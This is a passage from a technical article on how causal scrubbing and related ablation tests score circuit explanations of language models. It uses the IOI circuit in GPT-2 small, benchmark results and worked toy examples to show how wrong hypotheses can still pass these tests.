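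3. The name movers also compute a key and a value at S2, using the same residual stream. They can therefore receive the induction heads' output directly, without the S-inhibition heads. The diagram does not include this path.

The paper's test doesn't block the direct path in step 3. The induction heads at S2 belong to the circuit, so they keep their real output, and every later head can read it. Causal scrubbing also gives the S-inhibition heads the real output, but it computes the name movers' keys and values at S2 using the induction heads' output from the Tom and Anna prompt. If the name movers normally use the direct path, the scrubbed model does worse, but the paper's test counts that path's contribution as part of the circuit's performance, even though the explanation doesn't include the path.

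The example shows how the tests differ, but this path may account for little of the gap. The Tom and Anna prompt also repeats a name. If prompts from the same template keep the names in the same order, as the paper's list of templates suggests, the repeat is in the same place. Both prompts then give the induction heads nearly the same information about position, which is mainly what those heads contribute.

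Wang and colleagues had made a similar swap, replacing the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with the same heads' output on prompts that had different names in the same positions. The drop in logit difference was less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Miller and colleagues' results also fit poorly with this explanation. The scores went up when they ablated individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, although they did not test complete paths as Variengien did.

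No one can tell from the two published scores how much each explanation contributes, because Variengien changed both the replacement values and the treatment of paths. Separating them would take two more experiments, one that resamples whole heads and one that uses mean ablation on paths. Both should use the same replacement prompts, which also differed between the paper's test and Variengien's:

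| Replacement for a head's output | Names | Indicates that a name repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Average over IOI prompts (the authors' early version) | Blurred | Yes |
| Average over three-name prompts (the published 87%) | Blurred | No |
| One other IOI prompt (Variengien's test) | Specific but wrong | Yes |

Variengien's test therefore preserves the same kind of information that leaked in the authors' early version. Another result in the paper suggests this could matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on prompts with random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. A hypothesis that treated these heads as irrelevant might keep more than two-thirds of the logit difference, even though the heads are central to the explanation.

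This follows from the design of causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between items in a dataset and so cannot test for information that all the items share. A test of how the model detects the repeated name should include replacement prompts in which no name repeats, or in which the other name does. The circuit could then score below 50% if paths outside it normally help to detect the repeat.

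### Variengien's own reading

Variengien wrote that he was not sure how to interpret the numbers. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small achieves a high logit difference on IOI, but that many other paths matter too, and he could not describe them succinctly. He was convinced by the results that the explanation was worse than he had thought from the 87%, but he did not consider them low enough to strongly question the paper's claims.

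This is a fair reading of most of those claims. The evidence that name movers copy names, or that S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, comes from separate experiments, which a low joint score does not overturn. The paper had also reported that the circuit failed its hardest test of completeness. The claim most in doubt is that the circuit "completes the bulk of this task". A score of 50% is only borderline support for it, especially since Experiment 1 allowed every MLP on the circuit's paths to contribute computation that the paper doesn't explain.

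His guess that few small sets of paths would do better is plausible, but he did not scrub any alternatives. He also reported only the two joint scores. Separate scores for each connection, like those for the induction heads' queries, keys and values, would show whether the missing half comes mainly from a few connections or from many that each contribute a little.

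## Measuring and reporting what the hypothesis leaves out

The usual induction explanation has a shortfall of 65%, and the two versions of the IOI explanation have shortfalls of 50% and 78%. A shortfall of 50% could mean that the hypothesis omits one important path or many minor ones, or that it works on only half of the prompts. The tester needs further measurements to tell these cases apart.

### What 0% and 100% stand for

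The percentage of loss recovered is hard to interpret without the losses that define 0% and 100%. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10, a large model has a loss of 3, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 3.5. The hypothesis then recovers 93% of the loss. But a model a hundredth of the size might also reach 3.5. If the behaviour of interest appears only in the large model, the missing 7% could contain all of it. Comparing the scrubbed model's loss with that of a smaller intact model is a useful check.

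A full statement of the induction result might be: "On passages chosen to favour induction, heads 1.5 and 1.6 reduce log loss by 0.053. The hypothesis recovered 35% of that reduction, leaving 0.034 unexplained. All replacements in a run came from one other passage."

It also helps to ablate the circuit itself and leave everything else intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports this result, which it calls completeness, next to faithfulness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the whole task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can do none of it. A circuit with high faithfulness and a completeness of 0.5 would have left out parts that can do half of the task without it. (Wang and colleagues' completeness test for IOI is a different one, which removes parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model.)

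### Restoring one path at a time

To find out which omissions matter, the tester can start from the fully scrubbed model and restore one path's original input. The rise in the score is what that path adds when everything else remains scrubbed.

Redwood's researchers got their separate scores for induction the opposite way, by scrubbing one part and leaving the others intact. They did not publish scores for restoring one part, but we can estimate these by multiplying the separate scores of the parts left scrubbed, since all the separate scores multiply to 36%, close to the joint score. For example, restoring only the query should give the product of the key and value scores, 0.79 × 0.90 = 71%, a gain of 35 points.

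| Part | Points lost when only this part is scrubbed | Estimated points gained when only this part is restored | Estimated average gain over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 49 | 35 | 42 |
| Key | 21 | 10 | 15 |
| Value | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 49 | 64 |

The shortfall to explain is 64 points under this rule. The losses from scrubbing add up to more than this, and the gains from restoring add up to less, because the effect of restoring one part depends on whether the others work. The last column gives the gain from restoring each part, averaged over the six possible orders in which the three parts can be restored. These averages, known as Shapley values, always add up to the full shortfall. With dozens of paths there are too many orders to try, but a random sample is enough for an estimate.

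Restoring a path can also lower the score. In the IOI circuit, the negative name movers lower the correct name's logit, so restoring their real inputs could reduce the logit difference. The tester should report gains and losses separately, because large gains and losses may nearly cancel and leave only a small shortfall.

### Splitting the score by prompt

The hypothesis may also work better on some prompts than on others. Researchers generate IOI prompts from templates, so the prompts are easy to sort, for example by the order of the names. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher when the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") than when it comes second.

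An average over the whole dataset can also hide failures tied to individual names. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the intact GPT-2 small on every sentence that fits the original templates with the repeated name first, about nine million in all. The model gave the wrong name the higher logit on 1.35% of them. Many of these failures had "Lisa" as the repeated name. When the other name was "Katie", the average logit difference was 0.02, compared with 1.82 when "Lisa" appeared with any other name. The standard deviation for Lisa and Katie was 1.19, so if the values were normally distributed, the model would be wrong on nearly half of these sentences.

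The Lisa result fits Variengien's suspicion that different names trigger different structures in the model, but does not establish this because ronakrm measured only the outputs. The result also matters for scoring, because when the original logit difference is close to 0, there is almost nothing for a hypothesis to recover and the percentage recovered becomes meaningless.

One of the researchers who found the circuit suggested that the object being given could also affect the model's prediction. "Gave a bone to" could continue with "a dog", whereas "gave a kiss to" makes a person's name more likely. If the model uses this information, it must do so with components that the IOI explanation does not mention.

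The tester can group prompts by the model's internal behaviour instead of guessing which groups matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates how much each connection contributes on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and then finds a circuit for each group. The paper also gives a good reason to do this. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a circuit found from a mixture of arithmetic prompts and prompts about objects in boxes had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box prompts. The circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box prompts. So the mixed circuit scored well by combining parts of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its score.

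Averages over small groups of prompts are uncertain. In Variengien's first experiment, the standard deviation across prompts was 57 percentage points, so the average for a group of ten has a standard error of 57 / √10 = 18 points. Someone who tries enough groupings will also find one that looks bad by chance, so it is best to confirm any pattern on new prompts.

A scatter plot shows much of this at once. Each prompt is a point, with the original model's result on the horizontal axis and the scrubbed model's on the vertical axis. If scrubbing changes nothing, the points lie on the diagonal. If it weakens the behaviour evenly, they lie on a shallower line. Two clusters suggest that the hypothesis describes one kind of prompt and fails on another. Colouring the points by template or name can then show what distinguishes the clusters.

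### Three ways to compare the models

The size of the shortfall depends on how the tester compares the scrubbed model with the original. There are three common choices:

- **Difference of mean losses.** Average each model's loss over all examples, then subtract. Redwood's loss recovered uses this comparison.
- **Mean absolute difference.** Find how much the loss changed on each example, ignore the sign, then average.
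- **Divergence between output distributions.** Compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all answers, where p is the original model's probability and q is the scrubbed model's.

The next table applies each of these to three small cases. The model chooses between two answers in the first two cases and among three in the third.

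| What scrubbing does | Difference of mean losses | Mean absolute difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the right answer from 90% to 50% on every prompt | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Lowers it from 90% to 50% on half of the prompts and raises it from 50% to 90% on the other half | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Leaves the right answer at 50% but changes the two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

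The hypothesis looks perfect by mean loss in the second and third cases. In the second, the scrubbed model behaves differently on every prompt, but the increases and decreases in loss cancel out. In the third, the scrubbed model has the same loss as the original on every prompt, because loss depends only on the probability of the right answer.

### The dispute over noise

Redwood Research chose the difference of mean losses as its metric because part of what a model does may be noise, and a metric that counts every change in behaviour would require the tester to explain that noise. A randomly initialised model, for example, is "doing 'nothing interesting'", but its outputs vary from one input to the next, so a complete account of its behaviour would be long.

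A reader of the appendix objected that the average loss can stay the same even when the model's behaviour changes completely. Suppose a model has learned to output sin(x), and the tester measures its squared error on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, the average error is 1/2. A scrubbed model that outputs cos(x) has the same average error, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Yet the average squared distance between the two outputs is 1, twice the error of either model. The reader proposed favouring hypotheses that give both a low loss and outputs close to the original model's.

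A reply defended the average, first by arguing that the tester is free to choose what to explain. Someone who wants to know why the model outputs sin(x) should measure distance from sin(x). Squared error is for explaining only why the model does as badly as it does on this data, and cos(x) does equally badly. The reply also argued that close outputs do not guarantee a complete explanation either. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis that includes only the first term reproduces the output exactly but misses the two terms that cancel. Similarly, some heads in the IOI circuit promote the correct name and others work against it.

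Both points are right, but neither removes the objection. Other critics have argued more generally that comparing two averages discards most of the information about how the models differ, while averaging the differences at least preserves the fact that they differ. The IOI circuit has this problem in practice. According to a later review by someone who had helped respond to the paper's referees, the circuit holds up poorly when the metric is the average absolute gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's.

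The second row of the table above is the kind of case in dispute. There may be nothing to explain if the model is confident on an arbitrary half of the prompts, but the hypothesis has missed something real if the model is confident on prompts with certain names. To look for this difference, the tester can repeat the run with several sets of replacement inputs. Changes that vary from one set to another come from the random draw. If the same prompts change in the same way every time, and a feature such as a name predicts which ones, the changes are hard to dismiss as noise.

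The choice of metric also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Mean loss is a reasonable starting point for explaining why a model usually succeeds, but finding rare failures requires results for each example. All three metrics come from the same scrubbed runs, so reporting them all takes little extra work. Redwood also warned in its reply that a circuit that does well on only one metric has probably been fitted to it.

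### How far the IOI score moves with the setup

The figure of 87% for the IOI circuit depends on several decisions that have nothing to do with the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six ways in which ablation experiments differ:

- how finely the tester divides the model (layers, heads or neurons)
- whether the tester replaces whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what the replacement is (zero, an average, noise or another input's activation)
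- whether the replacement applies at every token position or only at some
- whether the tester starts from a normal run and damages it, or starts from an altered prompt and restores it
- whether the tester intervenes on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then varied the IOI test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
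|---|---|
| Replace connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, close to 150% on average |
| Use another prompt's activations instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Replace at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

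The first result is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections at specific positions, so replacing everything except those connections matches their claim most closely. This gives a score far above 100%, which means the circuit must omit connections that reduce the preference for the correct name. A score of 150% is as far from the original behaviour as a score of 50%.

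Wang and colleagues averaged over only about seven prompts per template. An average over so few prompts is still biased towards particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. Averaging over more prompts reduces this bias.

The last row of the table depends only on arithmetic. Suppose one prompt has a logit difference of 4 that falls to 3, and another has a difference of 0.1 that rises to 1. The averages are 2.05 before and 2 after, so the circuit keeps 98%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt separately, we get 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Some prompts in the IOI data reached tens of thousands of percent in this way. Reporting the median or plotting the logit differences avoids the problem.

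Even when the method was held constant, scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. They did not test complete paths, so none of their figures replaces Variengien's 50% and 22%.

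The choice of replacement prompts also affects which heads seem to matter. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares three-name prompts with prompts that exchange one name for another. One induction head ranks second among all the heads in the model with three-name prompts, but none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 with exchanged names. These heads contribute almost entirely by changing what other heads do, and exchanging names leaves most of that contribution in place.

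Miller and colleagues argue that none of these setups has to be the correct one. They use tiny transformers compiled from known code, so that the right circuit is not in doubt. One such model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the right circuit and resampling to search for it, and its three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

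For IOI, the equivalent question is whether the explanation should cover how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next. Zero ablation includes that in the task, while averaging over similar sentences treats it as given. The shortfall depends on both the hypothesis and the setup, so two shortfalls are comparable only if the setups match.

### Prompts where the stated algorithm gives no answer

A score also covers only the prompts in the dataset. The algorithm proposed for IOI removes any name that occurs twice, so if both names occur twice, it has none left to output. Wang and colleagues exploited this gap by repeating "Mary" in adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make the model fail.

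| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| With an extra sentence about John, the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| With an extra sentence about Mary, the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The middle row is a control. Even on the prompts where the algorithm gives no answer, the model ranked the correct name higher more than three-quarters of the time and kept about a third of the usual logit difference, so something outside the algorithm must be distinguishing the names. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not investigate further. They also acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

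In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the usual kind of prompt with an added clause saying that Mary was happy, so that both names occur twice. The model still answered "Mary", with about 89% confidence. They found that it reuses all of the circuit's components on prompts like this, with some additional connections feeding into them, so the circuit generalises better than the algorithm that is supposed to describe it.

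A 2026 forum post tested a subtler repetition with 128 pairs of prompts such as "John and Mary went to Mary Park" and "John and Mary went to Cedar Park", each followed by "John gave a drink to". If the model removed every repeated name, "Mary Park" should have greatly reduced the logit difference. The average drop was only 0.23, with a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.38. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt.

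In the park prompts, the duplicate-token heads put more than half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none in the control prompts. But the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John", so the signal about "Mary" apparently had little effect. This reading of the attention patterns is plausible, but the author did no patching to confirm it and asked readers whether the test reflected the original claims correctly.

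It reflects the stated algorithm fairly, but the circuit implies a narrower prediction. In the circuit, information about a repeated name matters only if the S-inhibition heads read it, and they read mainly from the second "John". That could explain why repeating "Mary" in the name of a park has so little effect, but it leaves open why "Mary had a good day" has so much more. The S-inhibition heads may attend to the subject of a sentence, which "Mary" is in that case but not in "Mary Park". Researchers could test this by patching those heads on both kinds of prompt.

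The differences extend to circuits found automatically. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared seven pairs of IOI variants in GPT-2 small, finding a circuit for each variant and testing it on the other. In six pairs, only one of the circuits worked on the other variant, and in the seventh neither did. A report of an IOI score should therefore include the templates and, ideally, a score on at least one variant that the tester did not use to develop the hypothesis.

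### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits

Researchers had trouble telling whether new methods for finding circuits were improving because there were so many possible setups. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, the prompts and the replacement for each prompt. IOI is one of its four tasks. The final test uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

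The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit C with activations from the paired prompt and calculates

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model do the task, and others wanted to find every part that affects the result, including parts that hurt performance. The benchmark has a metric for each purpose. A method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and the benchmark plots f against circuit size.

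- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. Higher is better, and values above 1 are possible.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and a circuit that outperforms the model loses as much as one that falls equally far short.

CMD is closer than CPR to measuring a shortfall, because it counts the 150% score discussed above as an error of 50 points, whereas CPR counts it as a better result.

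*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on this benchmark. The table gives scores for IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | – |
| Gradient-based estimate of each connection's effect (EAP-IG-inputs, an existing method) | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of three such estimates (P-Ens) | 0.02 | 2.11 |
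| Average of four methods (Hybrid-Ens) | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Removal of connections with inconsistent effects, then optimised selection (ILP + PNR + bootstrapping) | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Scoring of complete paths (IPE) | 0.02 | 2.24 |

Three methods shared the best CMD, 0.02, and the best CPR was 2.43. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner because the ranking depends on the metric. The two sets of scores cannot come from the same circuits, since a CPR of 2.43 means that f was far above 1 on average, which would make CMD at least 1.4. The methods must have kept different connections for each metric, and a circuit that maximises performance is a poor description of what the model normally does.

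CMD depends mostly on large circuits, so a CMD of 0.02 doesn't mean that a small circuit falls short of the model by only 2%. Half of the area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the model's connections. If a method's circuits do nothing with up to 2% of the connections and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD is only about 0.03. By the same arithmetic, a method gets the random score of 0.75 if its circuits do nothing until they include more than half of the model. For an explanation small enough for a person to understand, the value of f at that size is more informative than CMD.

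The benchmark also includes a small model that the researchers trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, so they can check directly whether a method ranks the right connections above the others. A perfect score is 1. The best score in the competition report was 0.81, from a method that scored 0.03 on CMD in GPT-2 small. The two figures come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a method can match a model's behaviour closely and still misidentify some of the connections responsible for it.

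Neither metric tests what the connections compute. A circuit in the benchmark is a list of connections, so it corresponds to the least specific kind of causal scrubbing hypothesis, one that identifies paths without describing the information they carry.

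## Wrong hypotheses that pass the test

If a hypothesis is right, the replacements it permits should leave the model's average performance unchanged. But performance can also stay the same when the hypothesis is wrong. In a comment after publication, Buck Shlegeris regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He would rather have said that it computes "a strong prediction made by your interp hypothesis", which the tester then compares with the truth. On this view, a failed prediction is strong evidence against a hypothesis, but a successful one supports it only to the extent that wrong hypotheses would have predicted something else.

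### A study with known answers

Scheurer and colleagues examined this problem in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023). They ran the method on small computational graphs they had written themselves, so they knew which hypotheses were right.

Their first graph adds four digits in a fixed order, ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order of adding the digits. Suppose a hypothesis claims that the graph starts with x₀ + x₂, and the input is (4, 9, 6, 1), whose sum is 20. Under this hypothesis, the first node's value can come from (7, 0, 3, 5), since x₀ + x₂ is 10 in both. But the node holds x₀ + x₁, which is 13 on the first input and 7 on the second. If x₂ and x₃ stay the same, the total becomes 14.

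The true order had a mean squared error of 0, and shuffled labels gave 68.2. For hypotheses in between, the loss rose with the number of additions they got wrong. Exchanging x₀ and x₁ did not change the loss, because their sum is the same either way.

This is a good result for the method, but the task was favourable because the graph's output is always correct, so any replacement that changes it must raise the loss. Several of the failures below occur only when the model makes errors that a replacement can remove.

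### Hypotheses too vague to be wrong

Another graph takes two digits from 1 to 9 and computes whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. Scheurer and colleagues described it with a single node, "x₀ is greater than x₁". The loss was 0, the same as for the correct description, while shuffled labels gave 0.49. The hypothesis omits the reciprocals the graph calculates, but it passes because its one node covers that whole part of the graph and scrubbing checks only that part's output.

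The two descriptions agree only because both numbers are positive, as a commenter pointed out. If x₀ is −1 and x₁ is 2, then 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, but x₀ is not greater than x₁. A tester who used only positive digits would make wrong predictions about negative ones, despite a perfect score. In the study's words, an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

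The remedy is to add nodes. A hypothesis with one node for "sorts the list" passes whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort. If the tester gives each step of quicksort its own node, the hypothesis should fail on a model that uses mergesort.

### Features that always occur together

Two features that sort the dataset into the same groups permit the same swaps, so they get the same score.

Suppose the repeated name comes first in every IOI prompt in a dataset, as it does in the John and Mary sentence. The hypothesis that the model suppresses the repeated name will then score the same as the hypothesis that it suppresses the first name. Prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and still repeat John would distinguish the two hypotheses.

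The features don't have to match perfectly. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" by reading feature A, which is "yes" in half of the inputs and always gives the right answer. The hypothesis names feature B instead, and B disagrees with A in a fraction ε of cases, equally often in each direction. The program replaces the input with another that has the same B. The scrubbed model is wrong when exactly one of the two inputs is an exception, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Shuffled labels give an error rate of 1/2, so

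score = 1 − 4ε(1 − ε)

The wrong hypothesis scores 96% if the features disagree on 1% of inputs and 81% if they disagree on 5%. Redwood Research regards this as a common way for a hypothesis to be partly right, and how much it matters depends on how reliable someone needs the hypothesis to be. The 96% score doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do on the inputs where the features disagree.

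### Leaving out what lowers performance

A model may use a rule that works only in some situations and have other components that suppress the rule elsewhere. On a dataset where the rule always works, those components only reduce the model's performance. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers in the IOI circuit as an example.

Leaving such components out of a hypothesis can hide a second omission. Suppose a logit difference of 3 has three sources: path A adds 3, path B adds 1, and path C subtracts 1. Suppose also that B and C contribute nothing on average when their activations come from another prompt. A hypothesis that includes only A then keeps the full logit difference of 3 and scores 100%, although it omits B, which contributes a third as much as A. Adding C makes the hypothesis more complete but lowers its score to 67%, and adding B as well brings the score back to 100%.

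### Resampling that removes harmful correlations

Scrubbing can also make a model's own errors smaller. Redwood Research discusses a neuron that stores two unrelated variables at once, so each interferes with the model's reading of the other. The tester can write the model's output as the intended signal plus an interference term, and claim that the interference is unimportant. Scrubbing then replaces the interference term with its value on another random input. This changes which inputs have errors, but the average size of the errors stays about the same, and the hypothesis rightly passes.

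A wrong hypothesis can pass if the tester splits the interference into two parts that the program draws from separate inputs. Suppose each part is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the original model the parts always agree, so the error is +2 or −2 and the squared error is 4. When they are drawn separately, they cancel half the time, and the mean squared error falls to 2. The hypothesis could then omit a component that normally reduces the squared error by 2, which would return the loss to 4 and give a score of 100%.

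Redwood's rule is that unimportant inputs to the same node share one source. The rule prevents this problem if both parts feed into one node, but not if they reach the output through different nodes.

### Cancellation

Scheurer and colleagues found a more general failure, which they call cancellation: gains on some inputs offset losses on others.

In their first example, the input is two bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The model returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit, so the program may replace an input with any other that has the same second bit.

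| Input | Label | Model's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original model's mean absolute error is 0.50, and the scrubbed model's was 0.51 over 10,000 samples. The study reports this as 100% of the loss recovered, but shuffled labels also give 0.50, so the formula divides zero by zero. The model does no better than chance, so the hypothesis has no performance to explain.

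The second example avoids this problem. The input is three digits from 0 to 9 followed by a fourth number, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all four. The model outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. Under the hypothesis, only the first three numbers matter, so the program can redraw the fourth.

- In half of the cases, the new last number is the same as the old one and the error is still 2.
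- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1. The sum is now 2 too low, which cancels the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2. Shuffled labels gave 6.0, so the score is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%. But the model uses the last number every time, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Squared error would barely have revealed the mistake. The original loss would be 4, the scrubbed loss 6, and the loss with shuffled labels about 55.5, which gives a score of 96%. Checking each input separately would have revealed the mistake, since half of the errors changed by 2. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this check and caution against relying on averages when a model performs poorly on the task. A model with a high loss makes more mistakes that scrubbing with a wrong hypothesis can correct by accident.

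The gains and losses don't have to balance. Redwood Research describes a model that must guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code the model can't compute. Each question is either easy or hard.

| Question | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best policy is to guess on easy questions, which scores 0.5 on average, and to answer "I don't know" on hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the model averages 0.25.

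The false hypothesis claims that the model guesses on easy questions and gives the correct answer on hard ones. If the answer to a hard question is 1, the program may replace the question with any other input for which the hypothesis gives 1. Half of these are hard questions, where the model answers "I don't know". The other half are easy questions on which the model guesses 1, which is the right answer to the original question. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 on hard questions. Its average on easy questions drops to 0.25, because half of its guesses are replaced by "I don't know". Its overall average is about 2.6, ten times the original.

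Here the tester used the correct answer to form the groups, so the choice of replacement gave the model information it never had. A result ten times too good would be suspicious, but a smaller gain of this kind could go unnoticed if it made up for something the hypothesis left out.

### Making the test harder to pass

Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false hypothesis. It instead proposes an adversary, a person or program that tries to change the score as much as possible by adding detail to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version do. If the original hypothesis is true and already includes everything that matters, no addition should change the score much.

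This works on several of the cases above. An adversary can add path C to the hypothesis about the logit difference, which lowers the score from 100% to 67%. For the hash problem, the adversary can require easy questions to replace easy ones and hard questions to replace hard ones, which returns the average to 0.25. The adversary can also tie the two halves of the interference term together in the same way.

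Shlegeris later suggested testing a hypothesis with whichever set of permitted swaps makes it look worst. He thought this was equivalent to adding an adversary. Another commenter disagreed, because a tester could also replace every member of a group with the same, worst member, which an adversary cannot reproduce by adding detail to the hypothesis. This difference matters in the two cancellation examples. The losses below follow from the examples' definitions.

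| Version of the test | Loss in the XOR example | Loss in the sum example |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ordinary causal scrubbing | 0.50 | 2 |
| An adversary adds detail | up to 0.75 | 2 |
| One replacement for each whole group | 0.50 | up to 3 |
| Worst permitted replacement for each input | 1.00 | 3 |

In the XOR example, an adversary can forbid swaps between 01 and 11, which raise the score, and still allow swaps between 00 and 10, which lower it. In the sum example, adding detail does not help the adversary, because however finely the inputs are divided, random draws within a group produce +1 and −1 as often as the group contains them, so gains and losses still balance. Always choosing a replacement that ends in +1 breaks the balance and lowers the score from 100% to 75%.

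Taking the worst replacement for each input catches both examples, but one of the study's authors expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. A hypothesis that fails on a few rare inputs could look as bad as one that fails everywhere, if those inputs were available as replacements for all other inputs.

The adversary also needs a way to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the model's graph differently. Redwood had no general method for this, and neither did the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had worked on much the same problem. Redwood called this gap "pretty bad" because rewriting the graph is important in practice.

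A reader of the original post proposed a different addition, which was to make changes that should alter the model's behaviour and check that they do. One of the developers thought this might be a good idea, but noted that such changes can push the model into states it never normally reaches, where it might behave strangely even if the hypothesis were correct.

The objection is weaker when ordinary inputs can provide the change. In the XOR example, the hypothesis implies that changing the second bit changes the output. The dataset contains all four inputs, and trying them shows that it doesn't. But this kind of test checks only the features named in a hypothesis. It would pass the false hypothesis about the sum, which is right that the first three numbers matter and wrong only about the fourth.

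*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that ablating the parts a circuit includes destroyed performance. The same circuits did not meet causal scrubbing's standard, and even one of its two kinds of replacement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. So causal scrubbing, though wrong hypotheses can pass it, may still be too strict for explanations that researchers consider useful.

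The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related tests and full causal abstraction as the strictest. Between them it places a method that compares the network with the explanation only one step after each intervention. The ranking is approximate, since causal scrubbing rejects some explanations that causal abstraction accepts.

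### Several circuits for one behaviour

So far, each wrong hypothesis has had a right one to compare it with. Researchers have recently examined whether a trained network has a single right explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly when run alone. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

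They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, at least one for each algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy includes tests in which the output should change, so adding such tests does not guarantee a unique answer.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one either.

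Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a problem. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying quantities. But explanations that give the same predictions for every input in a dataset may give different predictions for new inputs, so anyone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on those has a reason to care which explanation is right.

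Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for IOI in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both ranked the correct name above the repeated one on every prompt. After twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

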